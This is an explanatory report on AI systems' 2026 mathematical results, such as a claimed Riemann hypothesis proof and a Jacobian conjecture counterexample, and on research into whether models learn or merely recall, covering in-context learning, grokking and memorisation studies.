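By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model had similarly disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks areas or volumes near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the original. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map that sends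 (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it.

Anyone can check such a counterexample by computing the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means it has no inverse. Finding the counterexample was harder. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) suggests that the AI combined an intuition acquired in training with a long computer search. The mathematician Terence Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force alone would have found it.

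### The Riemann hypothesis and human help

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge's proof also covers a family of related functions. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean code without a paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

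A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks:

1. Experts in number theory had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics in Lean.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same file.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem in the code is exactly the one in Mathlib.
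4. Several proof checkers by different authors accepted every step. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

The theorem's statement needs to be checked separately, because a program can verify a correct proof of the wrong theorem. For example, someone might define the zeta function slightly incorrectly and then prove something easy about it.

These checks establish that the proof is correct, but not who had the ideas. Alpöge had guided Claude for months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

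Claude had also tried the problem in August with much less help. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that the attempt failed but raised the known lower bound on the share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Nobody has tried the same version of Claude with and without Alpöge's guidance, so it is unclear whether that guidance accounts for the rest of the progress.

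Even the people involved sometimes cannot tell how much of a solution came from the AI. Epoch AI keeps a list of open problems and counts one as "solved by AI" only if the AI clearly contributed the core ideas. It refused to count one solution after an author said that nobody could clearly separate the human reasoning from the AI's.

Less famous work is therefore better evidence than the Riemann proof for the claim that a model can find new results by itself. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. The company said that a single AI agent had produced almost all of them from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). A prompt could contain a hint, and OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results. But it is unlikely that people had worked out the main ideas for hundreds of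 open problems and put them in the prompts. On a smaller scale, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced PhD-level research for Gowers, a Fields medallist, in about an hour in May, without serious mathematical input from him.

The date of a problem also doesn't rule out that a model drew on other people's unpublished work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that mathematicians had been exchanging rumours about where the proof came from, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

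### Stored solutions and known techniques

One clear exception would refute the claim that language models only repeat stored solutions, and there are now many. No model could have stored a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, because nobody had one. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls results such as the one on unit distances an "existence proof" that AI can contribute significantly to research.

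The claim fails even if the results were selectively reported. The objection that humans helped is more serious for the Riemann hypothesis, but not for results that came from a single prompt.

A more cautious sceptic can say that models only recombine known techniques, and there is a good deal of evidence for something like this. In May, Castelvecchi (2026) judged in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that the systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer called two of OpenAI's October solutions "deeply creative". Both used one of his favourite tricks, which replaces a geometric space with a related object from another branch of mathematics, although the two problems had almost nothing in common.

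But Sauer also repeats a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and keep reusing them. If so, reusing techniques does not distinguish models from people, and the sceptic needs to say what would count as a new technique. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the First Proof mathematicians, came close to doing so. He compared the models' proofs to 19th-century mathematics because they assembled existing tools, whereas a modern mathematician would often invent a concept that makes the problem easier. Other mathematicians who reviewed one of the First Proof submissions found it beautiful and said they would never have thought of its approach.

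### How often the proofs are right

Users can't judge from a list of solved problems how likely the next proof is to be correct, but the figures for OpenAI's October release allow a partial answer. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. The 372 with results are about 9% of these. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The fully solved problems are about 6% of all those posed, which is remarkable for problems that had resisted experts, but the model still failed on most of them.

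Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn 3 of the proofs and repaired 14. Together these are under 5% of the total, a rate Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. This is a lower limit, because people had not had time to read most of the papers. Another 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Errors can also spread between papers. For example, the release's proof that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions depends on two other new results in the release.

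The figures describe only what OpenAI chose to publish. To judge the model's reliability, we would also need to know how often it produced wrong proofs that OpenAI discarded. A company can make a rather unreliable model useful by running it many times and keeping only the proofs that pass a checker. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 3,000 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. A student who asks the same model a single question, without a checker, has no such protection against wrong answers. Vatter, a university mathematics teacher, found that models that could solve problems at the edge of research often made mistakes in basic logic.

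### Which problems suit the models

In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten major problems. Many of the best-known AI results up to then were counterexamples, and Gowers responded on his weblog with *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), where he asks whether models are especially good at finding them. He doubts it, partly because it is hard to define what counts as an example. A theorem of Ivan Vinogradov, for instance, can be written as "there is a number N such that every odd number above N is the sum of three primes". This has the form of a statement that something exists, but no mathematician would call it an example.

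Gowers's explanation starts from two obvious strengths of models. They know a lot of mathematics, and they can quickly try many ideas that a person would consider unpromising. These strengths help with some ways of finding an example, such as checking standard objects or picking an object at random and proving that it probably works. They help less with other methods, such as making a guess, working out why it fails and correcting it, because the solver has to judge whether an approach is making progress.

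Gowers calls this judgement a "nose" and thinks that models have less of it than good mathematicians. If a proof takes 12 steps with ten plausible choices at each, there are a trillion paths, too many to try. A mathematician who can reject all but two choices at each step has only 4,096 left. In his conversations with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, Gowers often received approaches that looked good until he thought about them. The model would also claim to have reduced his question to a narrower one, which sounded like progress at first but no longer did after it had happened five times.

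Gowers makes clear that this is informed opinion based on one person's experience, and he expected it to go out of date quickly. One part soon did, his claim that models' strongest theorems were mostly weaker than their strongest counterexamples. In October, OpenAI's model proved that the zeta function has no zeros in a wide strip where nobody had been able to exclude them, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Both results are general theorems, not counterexamples. However, the Riemann proof is weak evidence about the models' "nose", because Alpöge could supply his own.

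A count from December is also evidence against AI being especially good at finding counterexamples. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results people had obtained over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share as for the AI results, 21%, in OpenAI's October release.

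These shares cover only solved problems, so they don't measure the chance of solving each kind. If only a tenth of the problems a model tried had a counterexample, but a fifth of its successes were counterexamples, it would have been more than twice as likely to solve a problem that had a counterexample as one that didn't. This comparison is hard to make because nobody knows in advance which conjectures are false. The count does show that the models' successes are not mostly counterexamples, contrary to what many people had assumed in the summer.

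None of these results shows how a model finds a proof. Gowers points out that when an idea seems to come from deep thought, nobody can be sure it has no precedent in the literature. He proposes giving a carefully designed set of problems to weaker models trained on little of the mathematical literature, then looking at what the solved problems have in common.

The leading models have been trained on too much text for that experiment, and the supply of unsolved problems to test them on is shrinking. Willison (2026) quotes Tao's warning that AI is using up good open problems like a non-renewable resource. Once a model has solved a problem and its developer has published the proof, a later model may reproduce the proof from its training data.

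## Examples in the prompt: whether the model learns from them

A model can also pick up a method from its prompt. Given a few film reviews, each followed by the word "positive" or "negative", it will usually label the next review more accurately than it would without them. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's parameters, or weights, stay the same, and the effect ends when the examples are removed from the prompt.

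It was unclear from the start whether "learning" was the right word. The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context* quotes the definition in OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, in which a model uses abilities from its training "to rapidly adapt to or recognize the desired task". Of the two, only adapting to a new task would count as learning.

### What the examples might do

The model may infer from the examples the rule that connects the reviews to the labels. Or it may use them only to recognize that the task is sentiment classification and that the answer should be one of two words, and then rely on what it learned in training.

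Theorists have mostly developed the second idea. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) treats the model as inferring which hidden concept from its training data the prompt is about. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023), Wies, Levine and Shashua proved that, under mild assumptions, a model trained on a mixture of tasks can efficiently find the right one from examples. They concluded that in-context learning is more about identifying the task than learning it.

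The improvement could also have a less flattering explanation. The model may copy the label of whichever example looks most like the new review, or the examples may help it recall test items from its training data. *Memorization in In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2024) found that examples do bring out memorised text, and that the amount they bring out correlates very strongly with performance when examples help. The correlation doesn't prove that recall caused the improvement.

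### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues gave models 16 examples with the correct labels replaced by random ones from the same set, so a review calling a film dull might be labelled "positive". A model that inferred the rule from these examples should apparently have done much worse. The researchers tested six models, the largest of which was GPT-3, and scored the answers in two ways. They used 26 datasets, but only six of them for the two largest models.

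Scores fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and the models still did better than with no examples. Other changes usually lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most comparisons. With the more common scoring method, replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples help mainly by showing the model the possible labels, the kind of text and the format.

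The same study also tested examples whose labels were all wrong. On classification tasks, MetaICL, a small model with extra training in using examples, kept 92% of the benefit of having them, while the score of GPT-J, a larger model without that training, fell by nearly 10 points.

### A small case with swapped labels

The table shows why the choice of labels matters. Suppose the prompt contains the four reviews in the first rows, and the model then has to label "Warm and funny".

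| Review | Usual labels | Swapped labels | Invented labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joy from start to finish | positive | negative | foo |
| Dull from start to finish | negative | positive | bar |
| I laughed all evening | positive | negative | foo |
| I slept all evening | negative | positive | bar |
| **"Warm and funny", if the model infers the rule** | positive | negative | foo |
| **"Warm and funny", if it only recognises the task** | positive | positive | a guess |

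Both hypotheses predict the same answer when the examples use the usual labels, but different answers when the labels are swapped or invented. To detect a model that just copies the label of the most similar example, the tester could ask about "Never dull from start to finish". With invented labels, a model that copies would answer "bar", while one that applies the rule would answer "foo".

Random labels are less informative than they seem. Imagine a model that does learn from labels, but starts with odds of a million to one that "positive" has its usual meaning, and assumes that 10% of labels are mistakes. Each swapped label is then 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as probable if the meanings are swapped as if they are not. After n swapped examples, the odds in favour of swapped meanings are

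9ⁿ / 1,000,000.

These odds exceed one to one after seven examples and a billion to one after 16. If the labels are random, about half support the usual meanings and half count against them, so the factors roughly cancel and the model keeps using the usual meanings. Such a model would have lost little or no accuracy in Min and colleagues' main experiment, even though it takes every label into account.

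Labels that are always wrong are a better test, because this imaginary model would have reversed its answers. MetaICL didn't, which is good evidence that it was mostly recognising the task.

### Probabilities, more examples and larger models

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the random-label test with a more sensitive measure than accuracy, the average logarithm of the probability the model gives the right label. Accuracy counts only whether the right label is the more probable one. If a model gives the right label a probability of 0.95 with correctly labelled examples and 0.60 with randomly labelled ones, its accuracy stays the same, but the logarithm falls from −0.05 to −0.51.

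They tested models from the Llama and Falcon families on nine tasks, with every number of examples from zero to the most the prompt could hold. Llama-2-70B, their most capable model, did worse with random labels on all nine. On film reviews, the average log probability it gave the right label fell by 0.51, so the typical probability fell by about 40%. Smaller models also did worse in nearly every case where correct examples had helped them beat guessing.

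The change of measure explains only part of the disagreement with Min and colleagues. The damage from random labels grew with the number of examples, and Min's group stopped at 16. Larger models reacted more strongly, and only one of the models Min's group tested had more than 20 billion parameters. In the Llama models, accuracy itself often fell, sometimes almost to chance. The small losses that Min and colleagues measured are real, but they don't support the general conclusion that models ignore how examples are labelled.

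A model that only checked whether the labels fitted a familiar task would also become less confident, so a loss of confidence doesn't prove learning either. Kossen and colleagues therefore took private messages between two of them and asked models to identify who wrote each one. No training data could have contained these messages or described how the two writing styles differed. All but one of the models did better than chance, so those models must have learned something about the two writers from the examples.

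Models shown enough examples with swapped labels gave the swapped label well over half the time, which a model that only recognised the task would not do. But they remained less certain than with the usual labels, and their certainty levelled off, whereas the imaginary model above would have kept growing more certain. Telling the models that the labels were swapped helped at first but made no difference in the end. Arbitrary labels such as A and B were easier to learn than swapped ones and harder than the usual ones, and it didn't matter which of the two meant "positive". Kossen and colleagues conclude that preferences from training have a permanent effect that examples cannot overcome. "Permanent" is a little strong, because they ran out of room for more examples.

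Wei and colleagues claimed in 2023 that large models can override what they learned in training. Kossen's group disputes this, and part of the disagreement is over the word "override". Large models do give the swapped answer more often than not, but less confidently than they give the usual one.

Kossen and colleagues also changed the labels partway through the prompt. After equal numbers of examples with the usual and swapped labels, the models' predictions tended to follow whichever labelling came last. An ideal learner that assumed a single fixed rule would ignore the order of the examples.

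### Old concepts with new labels

A model that passes the swapped-label test may still rely heavily on what it learned in training, because "give the opposite of the sentiment" combines two things it already knows. In *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2024) tested three hypotheses. The model might select one task it already knows, run a general learning algorithm on the examples, or combine several known tasks into a new one. They call the last the structured task hypothesis.

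To test whether a model only selects a task it learned in training, researchers replaced each label with an unrelated word and used that word consistently. Such a task is unlikely to have been in the training data, so a model that could only select should have had to guess. Llama-2-70B started near chance but scored above 80% when given more examples.

Li and colleagues then kept the labels and transformed the text of the reviews by a fixed function. A general learning algorithm should have done about as well as before, but Llama scored at or below chance, however many examples it received. They take this as evidence that Llama does not use a general learning algorithm. However, the new task was much harder. A simple statistical classifier trained on the same examples scored only about 50%, against 41% for guessing. The transformation removed the meaning of the words, so people would have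 trouble with these reviews too. The result shows that Llama needed familiar text, but a learning algorithm that relies on knowing English would also have failed.

Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the algorithms theorists have proposed. Llama had to learn which random word stood for each category in a dataset of encyclopedia topics, and every test item had appeared among the examples. Llama scored 60%, while an ordinary linear regression scored almost 100%. When synonyms of the categories replaced the random words, Llama scored 96%.

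In support of the structured task hypothesis, Li and colleagues report that Llama learned a relabelled task better when it could also learn the relabelling as a separate task. The correlations were modest, between 0.34 and 0.42, and another possible explanation is that some words are awkward labels in any task. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because even an apparently random relabelling may count as a combination of known tasks. Li and colleagues show, for example, that a chain of synonyms can lead from "positive" to "tang". However, they found that longer chains were harder to learn, as the hypothesis predicts.

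Evidence from inside models supports a simple version of the idea. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave three models with three to four billion parameters example sentences labeled with words such as "foo" and "bar". As a model reads the examples, some of its attention heads store each sentence's class, such as pleasant or unpleasant, at the position of that sentence's label. When the model reaches a new sentence, other heads find the stored entries of the same class and copy their labels.

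Gao and Gao tested whether a model learns from the examples in its prompt by replacing one example sentence with a sentence of the opposite class while keeping the label. In one experiment, this cut the odds of the right answer about 18-fold, though the effect was much smaller in Llama-3.2-3B. As a control, they used a different sentence of the same class, which changed the odds by only about 8%. The model was therefore using the sentence's class and not its exact words. It had learned the classes in training, but it could only have learned from the prompt that "foo" was the label for pleasant sentences. Their account covers only simple labelling, mostly with two classes.

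### Made-up words and constructed languages

Invented languages rule out recall of the answers and can also separate copying from applying a rule. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave models prompts in which made-up words take endings for size and number:

- small dap = dap-il; big trum = trum-or
- one fen = fen-um; many pab = pab-nak
- small one gib = gib-il-um; small many vok = vok-il-nak; big one zud = zud-or-um

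The model then had to complete "big many wug". Combining the endings for "big" and "many" gives "wug-or-nak". Copying the endings of the closest example, "big one zud", gives "wug-or-um". The researchers chose new words and endings for every prompt and compared the probabilities of the two answers:

P(copy) = p(copied answer) / [p(copied answer) + p(rule's answer)].

Whether a language model learns a rule from examples in the prompt depends on the model. Of 17 models, six had a P(copy) of at least 0.70, eight were at 0.30 or below, and three were in between. Size didn't explain the difference, since Pythia with 12 billion parameters copied and Qwen3 with 1.7 billion applied the rule. When the researchers blocked the models' access to parts of the prompt, the copying models depended more on the ending in the closest example, and the others depended more on the word "many" in the question.

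In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) used constructed languages to test whether models can follow a description of rules, rather than infer rules from examples. Their prompts describe the rules of a language but give no examples of correct output. The study challenges the strong claim that models only reproduce superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. The researchers ran GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two settings of Qwen 50 times on each task.

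One task has a particularly good control for whether models merely repeat what is in the prompt. The prompt contained a list of letter pairs that are rare in English and an instruction to write a story in a language built from them. The control prompt contained the same list, but the instruction was to write an ordinary English story. If models merely repeated the prompt, the pairs should have been about equally common in both stories. In GPT-4o's stories, they typically made up 57% of all letter pairs when it was told to use them and 0.2% when it wasn't. Llama's stories showed no reliable difference.

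The hardest task was a translation with about 17 rules, in which the right answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with reasoning switched on had a median similarity to the right answer of 0.65, and it was sometimes exactly right. The median was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for both OLMo and Llama. Qwen's successes refute the claim that models can never do this, but all 50 runs used rewordings of one task, so they are weak evidence of how often Qwen could translate other sentences or languages.

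Models can also learn constructed languages through changes to their weights, as in *ConlangBench* (2026), where they trained on translated texts.

### A stricter definition of learning

De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, starts from a mathematical definition. A learner f sees examples from a distribution P, which says how probable each kind of input is. It has learned the task if, for any other distribution Q over the same inputs,

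Pr[error of f on inputs from Q ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ,

where ε and δ are small tolerances. The usual version of this theory tests the learner on the distribution its examples came from, so de Wynter's version is stricter.

The experiment tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5 on nine formal tasks, such as deciding whether a string has an even number of zeros or whether a list of moves leads through a maze. The prompts contained up to 100 examples, and the test inputs became less and less like them. Each model made 1.89 million predictions. Because 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong, a model that had learned a task perfectly would score 95%.

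With the best prompt for each task, the models averaged 94% at finding a fixed pattern in a string, 80% at telling whether a string had an even or odd number of zeros, and 61% at recognising reversed strings. They averaged 16% at calculating a vending machine's balance, the only task without a yes-or-no answer. Accuracy usually peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than the handful people often put in a prompt. With that many examples, replacing the instructions with random words made little difference, so the models must have got most of their information from the examples.

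Accuracy fell as the test inputs became less like the examples, most of all when the prompt asked for step-by-step working. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense but not a robust form of it. Some of the fall may not reflect a failure to learn, though, because the main analysis counted badly formatted answers as wrong. When those answers were excluded, the weakness of step-by-step prompts was hard to see. The study also left out reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to do better.

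### Whether the conclusions conflict

| Study | What counts as learning | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Getting the relation between inputs and labels from the examples | Little sign of it |
| Kossen and colleagues | Using the labels, overcoming earlier preferences, and giving all examples equal weight | Only the use of labels |
| Li and colleagues | Doing a task that was not in the training data | Yes, probably by combining known tasks |
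| de Wynter | Keeping errors low even on inputs unlike the examples | Weak |
| Zimmerman and colleagues | No definition; the test is whether a model follows a described rule | Yes, for some models and rules |

Most of these findings are compatible. A model can learn who wrote which message and still do badly on messages unlike the examples, just as a pupil can learn a method and fail to apply it to an unusual problem. But Min and Kossen disagree about the same question, and Kossen's later evidence is better, at least for larger models with many examples.

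The disagreement that remains once the definitions are fixed is whether a model can learn a relation between inputs that mean nothing to it. Llama 2 could not do so with the transformed reviews. But de Wynter's four models averaged 77% on one maze task when given 100 examples and no description of the task, where guessing would give about 50%. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a network trained on sequences with generic patterns and no real text that could still infer some of the structure of natural language from a prompt. That network cannot have been recognising a language from its training data, although an ordinary language model may work differently.

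De Wynter's models were newer than Llama 2, and mazes may have been easier to make sense of than scrambled reviews. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving the transformed reviews to newer models, with enough examples for a simple classifier to do well.

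## Models trained on data the experimenters control

Researchers who test a commercial model usually have to guess what was in its training data. If they train a model themselves, they know every example it has seen. They can withhold particular inputs, combinations of steps or problem lengths, and test the model on those. If the model solves a withheld problem, it can't be recalling that problem from training. As a control, the researchers can also train the same model again with one thing changed, which isn't possible with a finished product.

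The models in these experiments tend to be small, and many can do only one task, which is why Recht dismisses them as evidence about large language models.

### Filling in a table of sums

Addition modulo 5 keeps only the remainder after division by 5. For example, 3 + 4 is 7, which leaves 2. There are only 25 possible sums, and an experimenter can withhold some of them, marked here with question marks:

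| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | ? | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | ? | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | ? |
| **4** | ? | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on larger tables like this one. They replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols, which didn't show that 4 comes after 3, so a network could learn how the symbols were related only from the equations.

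Their best-known example is division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. (Modulo 5, 3/4 is 2, because 2 × 4 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.) The network trained on half of the table and got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it barely improved for about 100,000 steps, then got better until it was almost perfect at close to a million. Power and colleagues named this delayed jump "grokking". Anyone who stopped training after 50,000 steps would have seen a network that had only memorised its examples.

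For one table, which used the formula x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorised the training examples, even when those made up 95% of the table. These runs lasted 100,000 steps, so longer runs might have had a different result.

The delay depends on how the network is trained. When Power and colleagues trained on a larger share of the table, accuracy on the training and held-out parts rose closer together. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) deliberately produced delayed jumps in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated them in tasks like completing these tables.

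In *Arithmetic with Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) trained a small model on three quarters of the 16,384 sums of two seven-digit binary numbers and saw no delay. The model learned to add in under 50 passes through the training data and did almost as well on the remaining quarter. They then kept the same questions but replaced the answers with random ones, which a model can only memorise. After 1,000 passes, it got 87.8% of the training answers right but had not improved on the rest. Memorising thousands of answers was much harder for this model than learning to add, so it is not surprising that it learned to add.

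### How one network adds

Accuracy on withheld sums doesn't show how a network gets them right. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked this out for a transformer with a single layer. It learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and its accuracy on the other pairs jumped to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes. The procedure is the "Clock" algorithm that others later looked for in language models, and it has four steps:

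1. Turn each number into an angle. For a number a, the network stores cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers wind round the circle.
2. Add the angles. The network combines the stored values by the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Compare the total with every possible answer c by calculating cos(w(a + b − c)). This reaches its highest value, 1, when c is the right answer.
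4. Do the same for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), add up the results, and favour the answer with the highest total.

With modulus 5 and k = 1, each unit corresponds to 72 degrees. To add 3 and 4, the network would add 216 and 288 degrees to get 504, which is the same direction as 144 degrees, the angle for 2. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.31, and 0 and 4 get −0.81.

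With modulus 113, any single value of k gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998, which is easy to confuse with the right answer's 1. Adding the scores from several values of k solves this. If all five values count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2, because the five waves all peak at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Its answers got clearly worse when they removed any one of the five frequencies, but improved when they removed every frequency except those five, as one would expect if the rest was mostly noise or left over from memorising. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values calculated from simple trigonometric formulas, and accuracy didn't change.

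### What the mechanism adds to the accuracy score

In this case, accuracy alone rules out recall. The network had seen the reverse of only about 30% of the withheld pairs, so it could not have scored near 100% by recalling the answer to b + a when asked for a + b. Kripke's worry about "quus" does not apply either, because the researchers could check all 12,769 possible sums.

The mechanism explains things that the score can't, such as how far the skill extends. Maltoni and Ferrara point out that the trigonometric method is tuned to one modulus and doesn't carry over to others, whereas a written formula would. The model has therefore learned addition modulo 113, but not modular addition in general.

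Nanda and colleagues also used the five frequencies to trace when the network learned the general method. They went back to earlier versions of the network and measured how well each did with only those frequencies, and how well it did without them. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised sums and did not use the frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400 it relied on them more and more, even for sums it had memorised, while its results on withheld sums hardly changed. Those results jumped later, as the network lost what it had memorised. For thousands of passes, then, the network was acquiring a general competence that a test of its performance on withheld sums would have missed.

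Nanda and colleagues attribute the last phase to weight decay, a training rule that pulls the parameters towards zero and so favours the method that works with smaller ones. Their networks never made the jump without weight decay or a similar rule. But weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues saw the jump in their division example with it switched off.

Researchers can miss a mechanism by using the wrong analysis. Several groups had concluded that networks multiply by a messier method than the one they use for addition, one that involves every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the apparent messiness came from how the networks were analysed. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 5, for example, the powers of 2 run 1, 2, 4, 3 and then repeat. Multiplying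 4 (2²) by 3 (2³) gives 2⁵, which equals 2¹, or 2, because the powers repeat every four steps. When researchers order the numbers by exponent, they find that the network is again adding on a circle. Power and colleagues had already observed that the two tasks are indistinguishable to a network trained only on arbitrary symbols, which was a reason to doubt that it solved them differently.

### School problems with withheld solutions

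A sum modulo 113 takes one step, but in *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) used problems with up to 32 steps to test whether a small model could learn to choose its steps as well as carry them out. They wrote a program to generate the problems and trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2 on nothing else. They chose this over starting from an existing model and GSM8K because nobody could tell which similar problems the model had already seen.

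The problems describe quantities that depend on one another. In one problem, each dance studio might have 17 daypacks, each film studio might have 13 messenger backpacks, and the number of film studios at Central High might be the sum of those two numbers. The sentences come in random order, and some of the quantities are irrelevant. All arithmetic is modulo 23 to keep the numbers small, so Central High has 7 film studios rather than 30.

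To prevent the model from memorising the steps, the researchers reduced each solution to a template by removing its numbers and names. The harder set of problems has at least 90 trillion templates, while the model has only about 100 million parameters. A fixed rule assigned each template to either training or testing, so no test problem shared a template with a training problem, a safeguard that GSM8K variants with new numbers lack.

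The model solved over 99% of new problems at the lengths it had trained on, which went up to 21 steps. It also solved 96% of problems with 28 steps and 84% of those with 32. If its error rate per step had stayed the same as at 21 steps, it would have solved about 99% at 32. Even so, its accuracy fell far less than that of the small Llama model, which collapsed on slightly longer sums.

The model also hardly ever calculated a quantity that it didn't need. Suppose X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the problem is to find Y. The shortest solution leaves out E, and to write it the model has to identify E as irrelevant before it gets there. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read from the model's internal state which quantities were needed. Before the model had written a word of its solution, the classifier was right about 99% of the time at most lengths. Because a classifier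 can sometimes learn a task by itself, they also tried it on a network with random parameters, where it did much worse.

Ye and colleagues say the model plans its solutions internally. The classifier shows only that the model contains information about which quantities are necessary, and the researchers didn't change that information to see whether the solution changed too. Their better evidence is that when the model did include an unnecessary quantity, the classifier had usually marked it as necessary beforehand, which suggests that the model and the classifier were using the same faulty information.

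The experimenters could train as many models as they liked, so they also tested what a model needs in order to learn this skill. A network with 20 narrow layers solved 87% of the 32-step problems, while one with 4 wide layers and about twice as many parameters solved 27%.

Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, trained an 86-million-parameter model on worked solutions that follow an Indonesian method of teaching arithmetic from left to right. The model got over 80% of withheld problems right. Unlike the networks that memorised first, it began by learning to follow the written steps and only later produced intermediate results directly. A model that now retrieves an answer may therefore have learned the procedure earlier.

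### Knights and knaves

Researchers can also take a finished model and control only the last part of its training. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, using puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Anna says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knaves". Ben can't be a knight, because then his statement would be false. So he is a knave, and since his statement must be false, Anna is a knight.

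A small change can reverse the answer. If Ben says instead "Exactly one of us is a knave", then he is the knight and Anna is the knave. A model that has memorised the first puzzle may go on giving the old answer. Xie and colleagues built a memorisation score on this idea:

score = accuracy × (1 − consistency) = (number solved − number still solved after a change) / total.

Consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the puzzle is changed slightly. The score is accuracy × (1 − consistency), so a model that solves 90 of 100 puzzles, and 40 of those 90 after the change, scores 0.9 × (1 − 40/90) = 0.5.

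The score can be above zero even without memorisation. A model that reasons unreliably and solves any such puzzle with probability p will solve the original and fail the changed version with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Scores above 0.25 need another explanation if the changed puzzles are no harder than the originals.

The researchers fine-tuned (trained further) Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, mostly on 1,000 puzzles for each number of islanders. The models learned many of their training puzzles almost perfectly, and their memorisation scores on puzzles with eight islanders reached about 0.5. Llama's score was about 0.8 when the puzzles were changed to say that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, but that is a poor test of memory because a model, or a person, may simply forget that the words have swapped meanings.

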